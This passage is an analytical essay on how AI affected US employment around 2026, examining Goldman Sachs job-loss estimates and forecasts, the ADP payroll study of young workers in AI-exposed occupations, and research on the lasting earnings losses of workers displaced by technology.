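At the end of May, Sarah Dong and Joseph Briggs put the net loss at around 11,000 jobs a month in Goldman's *AI Adoption Tracker*. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Gen Z is losing the most in the AI economy*, attributed the improvement to data centre construction, which had added 212,000 jobs since 2022 and was adding about 9,000 a month, including work for electrical contractors and heating and cooling specialists. Peng had said she couldn't fully count these jobs or the extra demand from higher productivity and incomes. Lichtenberg mentioned no similar adjustment for the extra demand.

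Subtracting 9,000 from Peng's 16,000 leaves 7,000, so simple subtraction doesn't explain the change. If Dong and Briggs did subtract all the construction jobs, the loss elsewhere must have been about 20,000 a month, which is more than Peng's net figure. They may also have measured something slightly different, because the caption under the chart in Fortune refers to jobs lost "in AI-affected industries", while Peng had worked with occupations. Either way, the lower figure isn't evidence that AI had begun to eliminate fewer jobs.

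The construction jobs might not last, either. The American Edge Project, which Lichtenberg cited, expected the data-centre boom to create about 4.7 million temporary construction jobs but only 697,000 permanent ones. In a net figure, an opening for an electrician in Texas also cancels out a claims clerk's lost job in Ohio, though the clerk gains little from it.

Goldman's economists returned to the question in August with data from several countries. PYMNTS's *Goldman Finds Entry-Level Workers More Vulnerable to AI Displacement* (2026) reported that job openings had grown more slowly since the second half of 2022 in industries more exposed to AI automation. Call-centre employment was 39% below its earlier trend in the US, 33% below in Canada and 27% below in Germany. These gaps depend on how fast the industry would have kept growing, which nobody can observe. A year before, Briggs and Dong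 had found no significant link between exposure to AI and job growth, so the bank's view had changed considerably.

### Young workers in ADP's payroll records

The best-known evidence that AI affects hiring comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for employers of more than 26 million US workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Stanford University economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used ADP's records to follow between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month, all at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with, then divided them into five groups from least to most exposed.

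The economists then looked at workers aged 22 to 25. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment in this age group fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young workers at the start, the exposed occupations had about 89 at the end and the others had about 110, which is a gap of 19%. The economists therefore say that young workers' employment in exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others, although the actual fall was about 11%.

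Older workers in the same occupations showed no comparable gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%. Across all ages, employment in the single most exposed group grew by 4%, compared with 6% for the whole sample. Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that AI had not caused widespread job losses. Even among 22-to-25-year-olds, total employment fell by only 2%, because growth in less exposed occupations offset most of the decline in more exposed ones.

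The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people for exposed jobs, not because they pushed out the young workers they already had. The rate at which those workers left fell, and by at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. A software company that hires five graduates a year instead of ten will gradually employ fewer 23-year-olds without laying anyone off.

A company that hires fewer graduates doesn't announce a job cut, so Challenger records nothing. The Bureau counts no layoff either, and a graduate who has never had a job can't claim unemployment benefits. If AI's main effect in these years was on entry-level hiring, counting job cuts would miss most of it.

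### How much of the gap is due to AI

Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they have not shown that AI caused the gap. Their best evidence for a link comes from data on how people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Young workers' employment fell most in occupations where people mainly used Claude to automate tasks. It did not fall in the same way where people mainly used Claude to assist their own work, and employment of workers over 40 grew slightly faster in those occupations. High interest rates or a general slump in office work would not obviously produce this pattern.

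Other factors explain more when the economists adjust for them directly. The table shows how far employment growth for 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell short of growth in the least exposed fifth. These estimates come from firms that were in the data from 2018 on. The standard error measures how much an estimate could vary by chance. As a rough rule, a result is hard to trust unless it is at least twice its standard error.

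| Adjusted for | Shortfall (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 | 3.6 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 | 4.1 |
| Working from home | 15.2 | 4.6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 | 5.3 |
| All three | 8.0 | 5.7 |

Accounting for interest rates and remote work barely changes the shortfall, but accounting for education halves it, and the rest could be due to chance. This is the most serious objection to blaming AI. Occupations exposed to AI tend to employ graduates, so a poor job market for young graduates, whatever its cause, would produce much the same gap.

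The economists reply that AI may hurt some workers because of their education, in which case adjusting for education would remove part of AI's effect. Language models are good at the kind of written, standardised knowledge that universities teach, and new graduates have little else to offer an employer. The economists also found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, which a slump confined to graduates could not explain. Their reply is reasonable, and the smaller estimate may be too low, but the larger one is still doubtful.

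Timing raises a further doubt. Employment in more and less exposed occupations had already moved apart before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, when people in office jobs were better protected. Some of the later decline could be the end of that advantage. Against this, the economists note that exposed occupations were back at roughly their pre-pandemic position by November 2022, so the fall since then has taken them below it. The gap has also gone on widening, from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, long after interest rates peaked. (Earlier versions of the study gave 13% and 16%, but those came from a different calculation and should not be compared with the 19%.)

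### Why other studies find less

Several studies have found smaller effects or none. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026), which Brynjolfsson directs, summarised in a June research note two studies that seem to conflict. Johnston and Makridis found that employment had risen in sectors more exposed to AI. Tucker found that firms in exposed industries began hiring fewer early-career workers right after ChatGPT appeared, although some of that decline may have begun earlier.

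These two findings can both be true, because a sector can grow overall while employing fewer young people. If a sector with 10 young workers and 90 older ones loses two of the young workers and gains five older ones, its employment rises by 3% while its youngest group shrinks by a fifth. In the ADP sample, workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the total, so even large changes among them barely affect the overall figures.

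Johnston and Makridis also used data only up to 2024, and the gap in the ADP records has widened a good deal since the summer of 2025. A study that found nothing in 2024 could have been right then but out of date by 2026. The same may be true of the result Briggs and Dong reported in 2025.

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of employers. National household surveys show a gap in the same direction as ADP's, but weaker. ADP's clients in the study are larger than the average US employer and have more workers in exposed occupations, and the economists kept only firms that survived the whole period. The surveys represent the country better, but they include too few 22-to-25-year-olds in any one occupation for precise estimates. The true national gap is therefore probably smaller than 19%, but it is hard to say by how much.

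Researchers also disagree about layoffs and pay among exposed workers. Hyman and colleagues, whom Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite, found some signs of more layoffs among college-educated workers in exposed jobs in California, but the ADP records don't show a similar increase for young workers nationally. Peng found that the gap between entry-level and experienced workers' wages was about 3.3 percentage points wider in occupations one standard deviation more exposed to substitution. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that firms had changed how many people they employed but mostly left base pay alone.

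Several economists have tried a more direct test, comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't. The comparison is difficult because firms choose whether to adopt. A growing company may buy AI tools and hire more people in the same year, which makes AI appear to increase employment, while a struggling one may buy them to save on wages. Some firms may also stop hiring before they adopt AI because of what they expect it to do next year, and the comparison would count them as unaffected by AI.

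## What Goldman found in 40 years of worker histories

Payroll counts show little about what happens to people after they lose a job. Mei and Rindels studied this using federal surveys that began in 1979. Their note is available only through press quotations and summaries, which omit its margins of error and list of occupations.

### How the study worked

The Bureau of Labor Statistics sponsors the National Longitudinal Surveys, in which interviewers ask the same people about their jobs, pay and home lives as they age. Mei and Rindels used two groups, one born in the 1950s and 1960s and the other in the 1980s, Lichtenberg reported in April. The sample therefore contains nobody born in the 1970s and nobody younger than 36 in 2026. Ten-year results can cover only people who lost their jobs by about 2016, well before ChatGPT, because they require a decade of later interviews.

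For each decade since 1980, Mei and Rindels identified the occupations in which technology had driven the steepest falls in employment. The decade matters because a travel agent who lost her job in 1985 could expect other agencies to be hiring, but by 2003 she would have been competing with booking websites. They then followed the later careers of people who had lost jobs in these occupations.

A later Goldman report suggests which occupations were involved, though the April list may have differed. In *5年消失25%岗位，照片冲洗员、文员等面临淘汰*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, 赵 named 25 occupations that the bank's economists chose in October 2026 as examples of severe disruption by technology. They include photo processors, typists, file clerks, meter readers, telephone operators and bank tellers. On average, employment in these occupations fell by about 25% in the five years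 after the technology arrived. Photo processing lost nearly 60% of its jobs as digital cameras spread.

Mei and Rindels compared workers displaced by technology with people who never lost a job and with people who lost one in a trade that wasn't shrinking. The first comparison measures the combined harm of losing a job and of losing it in a shrinking trade. The second, such as between a displaced typist and a nurse whose hospital closed, isolates the extra harm of having worked in a shrinking trade, because both people lost their jobs.

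### The results for each comparison

| Outcome | Comparison group | Result for technology-displaced workers |
|---|---|---|
| Time to find a new job | Other displaced workers | About one month longer |
| Real earnings in the new job | Other displaced workers | A loss of more than 3%, against a negligible loss |
| Growth in real earnings over ten years | Other displaced workers | 5 percentage points less |
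| Growth in real earnings over ten years | Never-displaced workers | Nearly 10 percentage points less |
| Marriage, for those displaced at 25 to 35 | Never-displaced workers | Less likely at any given age |

About half of the gap of nearly 10 percentage points seems to be the usual effect of losing a job, and the study links only the other half to technology. By subtraction, other displaced workers' earnings also grew about 5 points less than those of people who were never displaced.

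The losses also built up over time. Yahoo Finance's *Goldman Sachs' Blunt Warning To Laid-Off Tech Workers* (2026) quotes the note as putting the loss on re-employment at just over 3%. If Mei and Rindels measured growth from the old salary, about 3 of the 10 points were lost by the first day of the new job, and the other 7 came later. Other displaced workers found new jobs at close to their old pay and still fell behind over the decade. Missed promotions and losing the new job could each explain some of that. Sor (2026), in *Goldman says AI disruption will have a 'scarring effect'*, reported that technology-displaced workers' risk of becoming unemployed again stayed high for ten years.

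### What the gap means on a $60,000 salary

Suppose three workers each earn $60,000. One keeps her job, another loses hers when her employer closes, and the third loses hers in an occupation that technology is shrinking. The growth rates below are invented, but the gaps between them are Goldman's, rounded. All amounts are adjusted for inflation.

| Worker | Real growth over ten years | Pay after ten years | Shortfall |
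|---|---|---|---|
| Never displaced | 25% | $75,000 | – |
| Displaced for other reasons | 20% | $72,000 | $3,000 |
| Displaced by technology | 15% | $69,000 | $6,000 |

The third worker ends up earning $6,000 a year less than the first, or 8% less. The $6,000 gap does not depend on the invented growth rates. If the never-displaced worker's pay had grown by only 5%, she would earn $63,000 after ten years, and the technology-displaced worker would earn $57,000, less than she earned at the start. Goldman's result fits either case, so it doesn't show that technology-displaced workers were worse off after ten years than before they lost their jobs.

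The total loss depends on how quickly the gap opens. If it widens steadily from 3% of the old salary, or $1,800, to $6,000 in the tenth year, the technology-displaced worker earns about $41,000 less over the decade than the worker who kept her job. In the first version of the example, that is 6% of what she would otherwise have earned. The $41,000 does not include the pay she lost during her months without work.

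### Why older studies found larger losses

Economists had been measuring the cost of job loss for decades before Goldman's note, and their best-known estimates are much larger than Goldman's. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993) combined official records of workers' earnings with information about their employers. It found that long-serving workers who left struggling firms lost an average of 25% of their yearly earnings in the long term.

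Davis and von Wachter (2011), in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, used Social Security records from 1974 to 2008 to study men who lost jobs in mass layoffs. Those laid off when national unemployment was below 6% lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of their previous earnings over 20 years, or $84,000 for someone who had earned $60,000 a year. This total discounts later losses by 5% a year, so $1,000 lost in the tenth year counts as about $614.

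Christopher Huckfeldt's *Understanding the Scarring Effect of Recessions* reports Davis and von Wachter's estimates that losing a job in an expansion cost workers 11.0% of the present value of their earnings, compared with 18.6% in a recession. The 6% in the salary example is only roughly comparable, because it covers ten years and leaves out time without work, but it suggests that Goldman found a smaller long-term loss.

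Much of the difference probably comes from the choice of workers. Jacobson and colleagues studied people with long service, and the men in Davis and von Wachter's study were under 50 and had been in their jobs for at least three years, according to NBER's *Recessions and the Cost of Job Loss* (2012). A man who has spent 15 years at a steelworks has a lot to lose, including his seniority and the value of knowing machines that no other employer owns. Goldman's survey groups also include people who lost a job in their twenties after a year or two.

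Even so, other displaced workers in Goldman's study lost surprisingly little on re-employment, almost nothing. *Sources of Displaced Workers' Long-Term Earnings Losses* (Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury, 2018) found that the hourly wages of people in Washington State who lost jobs during the Great Recession dropped at the time of displacement and recovered slowly.

The discrepancy may be partly due to the wage used as the baseline. Jacobson and colleagues found that workers' earnings begin to fall before they leave, as a struggling firm cuts overtime or freezes pay. Suppose a worker who normally earns $60,000 made only $57,000 in her last year and then finds a job at $57,000. She has lost nothing relative to her last year, but 5% relative to her normal pay. If Mei and Rindels used the last wage before displacement, they would have missed that part of the loss for both groups of displaced workers.

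### Homes, wealth and marriage

People whom technology displaced between the ages of 25 and 35 also built up less wealth, largely because they bought homes later. Someone who buys at 38 instead of 32 has made six fewer years of mortgage payments by the time she is 50. If house prices rose in the meantime, she also missed that gain and had to borrow more.

These workers were also less likely to be married at any given age than people who had never been displaced. Losing a job may well lead a couple to put off a wedding, but poor health or a move to a new city could make someone more likely both to lose a job and to stay single. Because the comparison group never lost a job, the finding also can't show whether losing a job to technology delays marriage more than an ordinary layoff does.

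The housing result has some independent support. Petrova, Schubert and colleagues (2026), in *Robotization and occupational mobility*, found that workers invest less in housing when their expected lifetime earnings decline. Workers' chances of moving into a better-paid occupation have fallen sharply since 2000, and the researchers attribute part of that fall to industrial robots.

Their work complicates Goldman's comparison, because robots can evidently hurt the prospects of people who keep their jobs. Goldman's never-displaced group would include a machine operator who was never laid off but missed the promotion to supervisor she would once have received. If there are many like her, the 10-percentage-point gap understates how much technology hurt workers as a whole.

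### Why the new jobs paid less

Mei and Rindels' main explanation is **occupational downgrading**. Workers displaced by technology tended to move into more routine occupations that needed fewer analytical and interpersonal skills. The economists thought the technology that eliminated these workers' jobs had probably also reduced the value of their skills.

The nurse whose hospital closed can take her skills to another hospital. But when newspapers start laying out their pages on computers, a typesetter who loses her job can't find anyone to pay for a skill that took her years to learn. After a long search, she might take a lower-paid job packing boxes in a warehouse. Because that work is routine, another machine may replace her there too. Moves like hers would help explain both the lower pay and the lasting risk of unemployment.

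Academic research gives this explanation considerable support. Huckfeldt found that after losing a job, workers who change occupation recover their earnings very differently from those who stay in the same one. J. Carter Braxton and Bledi Taska tested the role of technology more directly in *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss* (2023). They used the skills listed in online job advertisements to measure how much each occupation had changed, and estimated that technological change accounted for 45% of the fall in earnings after job loss. Workers who lacked the new skills moved to lower-paying occupations that still used their old ones.

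That leaves more than half of the fall to other causes. In the working paper that preceded their article, Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1992) reported large losses even among people who found new jobs in similar firms. They concluded that workers had mostly lost something about the old employment relationship that the data could not identify. It could be seniority, or a well-suited job that had taken years to find. The finding doesn't rule out downgrading, since a skilled machinist may join a similar firm as a labourer.

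Displaced workers may also earn less because their old employer paid more than others did for the same work. Lachowska and colleagues could test this because their records linked workers to firms, and they found that losing a higher-paying employer explained only 17% of the earnings losses. Downgrading is therefore still a good explanation for much of the lasting loss, especially in shrinking trades, though Goldman's study does not establish how much.

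### Who lost less

Younger, college-educated and urban workers had cumulative earnings losses about half as large as those of other technology-displaced workers. Mei and Rindels attributed this to their flexibility. Younger workers changed occupations more readily and often moved up into analytical work that new technology made more productive. Urban workers presumably also had more employers nearby. Graduates tend to live in cities, so these traits overlap, and the press accounts don't show how much each one helps on its own.

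Workers who had spent less time in the lost job also did better. In the October follow-up, which Lichtenberg covered, Mei said this was probably because their skills were less tied to one occupation and so easier to transfer.

Time in the job may matter more than age, because Jacobson and colleagues found that losses depended only slightly on age. All of their workers had long service, so the younger ones lacked the usual advantage of having just started. If tenure explains most of the age gap in Goldman's data, a 50-year-old who changed careers two years ago may be at less risk than a 38-year-old who has done the same job since leaving school. Articles that told older workers to worry and younger ones to relax may have misjudged who is most at risk.

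Workers who took a vocational or technical course within three years of losing their jobs also had about 2 percentage points more cumulative wage growth over the next decade, and they were 10 percentage points less likely to become unemployed again. On a $60,000 salary, the extra wage growth comes to about $1,200 a year by the tenth year, a fifth of the $6,000 gap. If the courses caused these differences, the lower risk of unemployment looks like the larger benefit.

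Mei and Rindels thought retraining helped because it moved people up into work that requires advanced skills and complements computers. Wallace quoted them in *Losing your job to AI doesn't just lead to unemployment* as saying that this also made the workers less exposed to later automation.

But people choose whether to retrain. Suppose 30 of 100 laid-off typists sign up for a bookkeeping course. They are more likely than the other 70 to have savings, good health and childcare, so they might have found better work even without the course. The bias can also run the other way, because a typist who quickly finds a good job has no reason to enrol. A fairer test would compare applicants to an oversubscribed course that admits people by lottery, because only chance would decide who got in.

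The CHRO Association, which represents heads of human resources, rightly called the retraining result encouraging, but the result is weak evidence that paying for more courses would produce the same gains. People who enrol only because a new programme pays them to might benefit less than those who sought out a course themselves.

### Losing a job in a recession

Recessions hurt technology-displaced workers more than other displaced workers. The gap between the two groups in time spent unemployed grew by about three weeks, from the usual month to about seven weeks. The gaps in the risk of becoming unemployed again and the risk of leaving the labour force each grew by 5 percentage points.

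This is probably the study's best-supported warning, because research using quite different data found something similar. Davis and von Wachter found that men who lost their jobs when unemployment was above 8% lost 2.8 years of earnings, twice as much as in good times. For someone earning $60,000 a year, the loss rises from $84,000 to $168,000. Their records cover all kinds of mass layoffs, so they confirm that losing a job in a recession generally does more lasting damage, but not Goldman's additional finding that recessions are especially hard on people from shrinking trades.

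Huckfeldt's explanation for the effect of recessions fits well with downgrading. In his model, employers in skilled occupations become choosier when the economy is weak, so some skilled workers have to settle for less skilled jobs. A bookkeeper who could have found another office job in 1998 may have had to work in a shop in 2009, and having the shop job on her CV may have made employers less likely to consider her for office work later.

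Recessions also complicate the main result. Mei and Rindels noted that firms shed routine jobs disproportionately in downturns. Lichtenberg reported in October that, according to Briggs's research, companies had historically saved automation layoffs for recessions. Workers displaced by technology are therefore more likely than other displaced workers to have lost their jobs during one. Unless the economists compared people who lost jobs in the same year, part of the 5-point gap between the two groups could reflect the effect of recessions.

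The recession estimates also rest on only a few episodes. Most people born in the 1980s were still at school or college during the 2001 recession, and the 2020 recession was too recent for ten years of follow-up. Any long-run evidence for that generation must therefore come almost entirely from the 2007 to 2009 recession, which was unusually severe.

### How much of the gap comes from the job loss

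Disrupted occupations differed from others in ways besides their exposure to technology. According to the CHRO Association's summary, they were shrinking and involved a lot of routine work. Pay in such occupations may grow slowly even for people who never lose their jobs.

In the salary example, pay grew by 25% for never-displaced workers in general and by 15% for the displaced typist. Suppose it grew by 20% for typists who kept their jobs. The displaced typist is then 10 points behind the average never-displaced worker but only 5 points behind her former colleagues. Losing her job accounts for 5 points of the gap, and her occupation accounts for the rest. To separate the two effects, a study has to compare displaced workers with people who kept their jobs in the same occupation.

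*Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline* (2023), by Per-Anders Edin and four co-authors, covers everyone in a declining occupation, whether or not they lost their jobs. They used Swedish records that included measures of workers' cognitive and other skills, so they could adjust for any differences in skill between these workers and others. They found that occupational decline reduced workers' average total earnings from 1986 to 2013 by no more than 2% to 5%. Workers who had started near the bottom of their occupation's pay scale lost about 8% to 11%.

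The modest Swedish losses don't contradict Goldman's. Many people in a declining occupation retire or leave before anyone dismisses them, while Mei and Rindels studied people who lost their jobs. Sweden also supports the unemployed more generously than the US does. But the Swedish results are a good reason not to apply Goldman's 10 points to everyone whose occupation AI might shrink, since many of those people will never lose a job.

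Industry and place can also distort the results. Jacobson and colleagues found that losses depended more on the local labour market and the worker's former industry than on age or sex. A factory town may lose jobs to robots and to imports in the same decade, and a worker there will struggle to find a new job whichever eliminated the old one. If Mei and Rindels attributed such job losses to technology, their estimate includes some of the damage from trade. Technology's effect is easier to isolate for an office clerk in a growing city.

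The never-displaced group is also a flawed comparison because it includes only people who kept their jobs through the whole period, an outcome nobody could have known in advance. A typist who narrowly escapes a layoff in 2001 may still lose her job in 2004. Comparing displaced workers only with people who never lost a job makes a single job loss look more harmful than it was. The 5-point gap with other displaced workers is therefore probably the more reliable of Goldman's two ten-year figures, despite the problem of timing.

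Sample size is another concern, mostly for the finer results. The surveys cover more than 20,000 people, but only some of them lost a job, and fewer lost one in a disrupted occupation. As a hypothetical example, suppose there were 700 such workers and their ten-year earnings growth had a standard deviation of 50 percentage points. The standard error of their average would be 50 divided by the square root of 700, or about 2 points. For a subgroup of 100, such as those displaced in a recession, it would be 5 points, as large as the gap between the two displaced groups. The overall gaps deserve more trust than the results for particular kinds of workers because they are based on larger samples.

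### Whether typists and photo processors are a guide to AI

There is a fair case for applying the study to AI, which can reduce the value of a skill at every employer at once, as desktop publishing did with typesetting. If that loss of value causes downgrading, AI should cause downgrading too.

But the past four decades may have been unusually calm. David Deming, Christopher Ong and Lawrence Summers found in *Technological Disruption in the Labor Market* that the years from 1990 to 2017 were less disruptive than any earlier period they measured, going back to 1880. A large part of Goldman's evidence comes from those years, when a displaced file clerk could look for work in other occupations, most of which were fairly stable. If AI shrinks many occupations at once, displaced workers will compete with one another for the remaining jobs, and their losses could be larger than any Goldman measured.

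AI could also spread slowly. Deming and his co-authors compare it to steam power and electricity, which changed work profoundly but over decades. Over that long a period, much of the adjustment can happen as people retire and newcomers choose other careers. But the economists also saw four signs that change had recently sped up. One was that employment had been falling in both low-paid and middle-paid occupations, whereas earlier it had fallen in middle-paid occupations and grown in low-paid and high-paid ones.

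The kind of work matters at least as much as the speed. Earlier technologies mostly took over routine tasks, and the workers who recovered best moved up into analytical jobs. Language models can do much analytical work, so a junior analyst today may have fewer such jobs to move into than a typist did in 1990. Graduates lost only about half as much in the past, partly because they moved into the sort of work that AI now does. Their smaller losses are therefore a poor basis for reassurance about workers in AI-exposed jobs today, even though those workers are more likely to have degrees.

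A more basic weakness in the study's hopeful conclusion about young people is that its evidence covers only those who had a job and lost it. Mei and Rindels wrote that younger workers had adjusted more flexibly in the past, "contrary to current concerns" about new graduates. But the ADP payroll records suggest that AI has affected young workers mainly by keeping them from being hired. A graduate who never gets a first job is not a displaced worker, because she has no old salary to compare with and few work skills to transfer.

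Occupations affected by past technologies seem to have shrunk mainly because more workers left, whereas the decline in the ADP data came from weaker hiring. In 19 of the 25 occupations on Goldman's October list, the share of workers leaving each year rose after the technology arrived, by an average of 3.8 percentage points. Hiring rates fell in only 13 of them, by an average of 0.7 points. A history of displaced workers is therefore a better guide to declines caused by workers leaving than to those caused by weaker hiring.

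Goldman's first results for people who lost AI-exposed jobs came in October 2026 and resembled the historical pattern. But those workers had lost their jobs in 2025 or later, so the ten-year comparison won't be possible for them until about 2035.

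## The forecast that AI could displace 6–7% of US workers

Mei and Rindels measured how much workers lose when technology displaces them. News outlets combined this with an older Goldman estimate that 6–7% of workers might lose their jobs to AI, which Joseph Briggs and Sarah Dong had published in August 2025. The estimate was a forecast for an economy with wide AI adoption. At the time, only 9.3% of companies had used generative AI in production during the previous two weeks, according to a US survey that Goldman Sachs cited.

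### Where the number came from

Briggs and Dong assumed that generative AI would raise productivity, the amount workers produce per hour, by about 15% in the US and other developed economies once companies had fully adopted it. They then looked at how many jobs earlier technologies had eliminated for a given gain in productivity. Edwards (2026), in *‘Humans could go the way of horses’*, quoted them as deriving the 6–7% from the two together. Dividing 6–7% by 15 gives the ratio they must have used, which is 0.40–0.47% of workers losing their jobs for each 1% that technology adds to productivity.

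The two economists also assessed more than 800 occupations to estimate where jobs would be lost. They considered how repetitive the tasks were, how much harm an error could do, how closely the tasks depended on each other, and how the value of the tasks AI could do compared with wages. They judged programmers, accountants, legal assistants and customer service representatives to be most at risk. Air traffic controllers were among the safest, presumably because a mistake could kill people.

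Goldman's baseline was 6–7%, and other assumptions gave results from 3% to 14%. *Goldman* (2025), from the Washington think tank AEI, used a workforce of 168 million, which makes the range 5 million to almost 24 million people. The baseline comes to roughly 11 million jobs, the number Fortune (2026) gave in March. AEI misread the forecast when it placed 6–7% "at the outer edge of possibility", since Goldman's own upper figure was twice as high.

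Briggs and Dong also estimated that 2.5% of employment, or about 4.2 million jobs, would be at risk if companies throughout the economy used AI only in the ways that some already did in 2025 and cut jobs in proportion to the time saved. More than half of the 6–7% therefore depended on companies finding further uses for AI.

### Eleven million displaced, one million unemployed

Briggs and Dong expected displaced workers to find other jobs, so the 11 million would not all be out of work at once. In August they estimated that unemployment would rise by half a percentage point while companies adopted AI. By January they put the peak increase at about 0.6 points, or 1 million people. They wrote that in the past the effect of a new technology on unemployment had disappeared after two years.

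The ten-year horizon Goldman Sachs set out in March 2026 accounts for most of the difference between 11 million and 1 million. If 11 million workers are displaced evenly over ten years, 1.1 million lose their jobs each year. If each takes a year to find a job, about 1.1 million are unemployed at any time, or 0.65% of the workforce. If each takes six months, half as many are unemployed.

Goldman's rule of thumb from past technologies gives a similar answer. Unemployment typically rose by 0.3 percentage points for each extra point of productivity growth due to technology. A 15% gain over ten years is about 1.5 points a year, which implies a rise in unemployment of about 0.45 points (1.5 × 0.3).

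Both calculations depend on how quickly companies displace workers. If they displaced the same 11 million people in three years, and each took a year to find work, about 3.7 million of them would be unemployed at any one time and the unemployment rate would rise by more than 2 percentage points. Briggs warned in March that the effects would be "much larger" if the job losses came early.

Displaced workers can also remain worse off after finding another job. Most of those in Goldman's historical study found work, but their pay still lagged ten years later. Unemployment could stay at or below 5% throughout the transition and millions of people could still earn less than they otherwise would have.

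### How the estimate rose to 9%

In June 2026, Briggs raised the estimate to about 9% of workers, or 15 million people over ten years, on a Goldman Sachs podcast. He still assumed a 15% productivity gain from AI, and the estimate rose because he changed the way of counting. According to PYMNTS, the old estimate was based on the stock of unemployed workers and the new one on the flow of workers out of their jobs.

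Suppose a technology displaces 100 people over a year and each spends three months looking for work. On an average day only 25 of them are unemployed, so estimates of displacement based on the unemployment rate will tend to be too low. The rate also leaves out people who give up looking, as 赵 noted in an account of Briggs's October report.

That report contains the ratio behind the new figure. Each 1% of productivity that came from technology had added 0.5 to 0.6 percentage points to cumulative job loss. Multiplying by 15 gives 7.5% to 9%. The 9% is the top of that range, so Briggs wrote "up to 9%" in October. Hiring had also fallen by about 0.2 points for each 1%, which produces a further 3% drag on employment. That 3% shouldn't be counted as displaced workers, because nobody loses a job when an employer leaves a post unfilled.

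Briggs estimated these ratios in two ways, first with figures for the whole economy and then by comparing industries' total factor productivity. This is the part of output growth that extra labour and equipment cannot explain, and it was adjusted for how intensively firms used their staff and machines. The two methods gave nearly the same results, which makes the ratio more credible as a description of the past, but both rely on technologies that came before AI.

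The forecast depends as much on the assumed productivity gain as on the ratio. The table applies the October ratio to other gains, again using a workforce of 168 million.

| Productivity gain from AI | Share of workers displaced | Number of workers |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5–3% | 4–5 million |
| 10% | 5–6% | 8–10 million |
| 15% (Goldman's assumption) | 7.5–9% | 13–15 million |
| 30% | 15–18% | 25–30 million |

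Each 5-point difference in the assumed productivity gain changes the result by 2.5 to 3 points, about as much as the whole revision in June. Readers who doubt that AI will raise productivity by 15% therefore have little reason to accept the 9%, which would be far too low if the gain were 30%. The last row also extrapolates the historical ratio a long way. Briggs compared even the 9% to the upheaval of the late 1990s and early 2000s, and nobody knows whether the ratio would hold for a larger upheaval.

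Briggs also changed how he described these 15 million workers, as Lichtenberg pointed out. In June he said they would be "reallocated to new positions", and by October he was calling them displaced. Both descriptions can fit the same person, such as a payroll clerk who loses her job and becomes a dental receptionist. PYMNTS wrote in its headline that AI "will eliminate" 15 million jobs, without mentioning that these workers could find new ones, and presented a conditional estimate as a certainty.

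### Why the layoffs may wait for a recession

In his October report, Briggs concluded that companies had mostly saved automation layoffs for economic slowdowns, and that a recession would therefore probably speed up job losses from AI and deepen the downturn.

His most striking evidence is the share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks, secretaries, machine operators and mechanics. The share held steady while the economy was growing but dropped in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and did not return to its earlier level after any of them. In October 2025 Goldman's David Mericle and Pierfrancesco Mei had cited a common explanation, that companies use recessions to reorganise and lay off people in their less productive areas. For example, an insurer may put off replacing its claims system while it is busy, because the change would disrupt paid work, and then go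 ahead when business is slow and it has to cut costs anyway.

The industry comparison also showed that a 1% productivity gain from technology normally raised unemployment by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points, and by 0.1 to 0.2 points more when the national unemployment rate was rising.

Briggs also found that the 25 disrupted occupations on his October list lost a further 4% of their jobs over five years for each point that national unemployment rose. At the average decline of 25%, an occupation with 100,000 workers would shrink to 75,000 in a steady economy, but to about 63,000 if unemployment rose by 3 points.

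A recession reduces employment in most occupations, but a 1-point rise in unemployment lowers total employment by only about 1% if the labour force stays the same size. The disrupted occupations were losing around four times that. Part of the excess may be unrelated to automation, because the 25 occupations include dockworkers and shipping clerks, who have less work whenever trade slows.

The routine-job evidence has a similar weakness. Factories lay off machine operators in every recession, and after 2001 many American factories were also losing orders to imports. Technology may have done more to stop the jobs coming back than to eliminate them. With only four recessions to study, it is hard to separate the two effects. Goldman's worker histories are a different kind of data, and they give Briggs's argument some support because they show that recessions widened the gap between technology-displaced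 workers and others.

If he is right, a calm 2026 is weak evidence about the total. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* that Goldman's economists, in their outlook for 2027, wrote that 2026 had begun with fears of an AI layoff wave but that layoffs had stayed historically low. In early November, new unemployment claims averaged 195,000 a week over four weeks, the lowest on record according to Goldman. The economists expected one more year like 2026, with growth of 2.4% and no recession, before AI displacement began to have a larger effect.

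Such a forecast is hard to test because it fits both few layoffs in good times and many layoffs in a recession, which would happen even without AI. The next recession and recovery will provide useful evidence by showing whether AI-exposed occupations lose more jobs, relative to other occupations, than they did in earlier recessions, and whether those jobs return.

### 92,000 a month against 15,341

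Readers of articles that gave the forecast alongside the March job cuts might compare the two. Eleven million workers over ten years is an average of about 92,000 a month. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report March 2026* (2026) listed 15,341 AI-attributed cuts for March, about one-sixth of that average. The difference does not show that Goldman exaggerated or that five-sixths of the job losses were being hidden.

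Goldman never expected the losses to be spread evenly over ten years. In February 2026, investingLive's *Goldman Sachs says AI is coming for the jobs market in 2026* (2026) reported the bank's base case for the year as about 20,000 job losses a month in AI-exposed industries, which new AI-related jobs elsewhere might offset. That would be 240,000 in a year, or 2% of 11 million. The March count looks roughly in line with 20,000 a month but far below the 92,000 a month that an even pace would imply. In June, Briggs estimated that AI was holding back job growth by 10,000 to 15,000 a month, somewhat less than the February figure and close to Peng's earlier 16,000.

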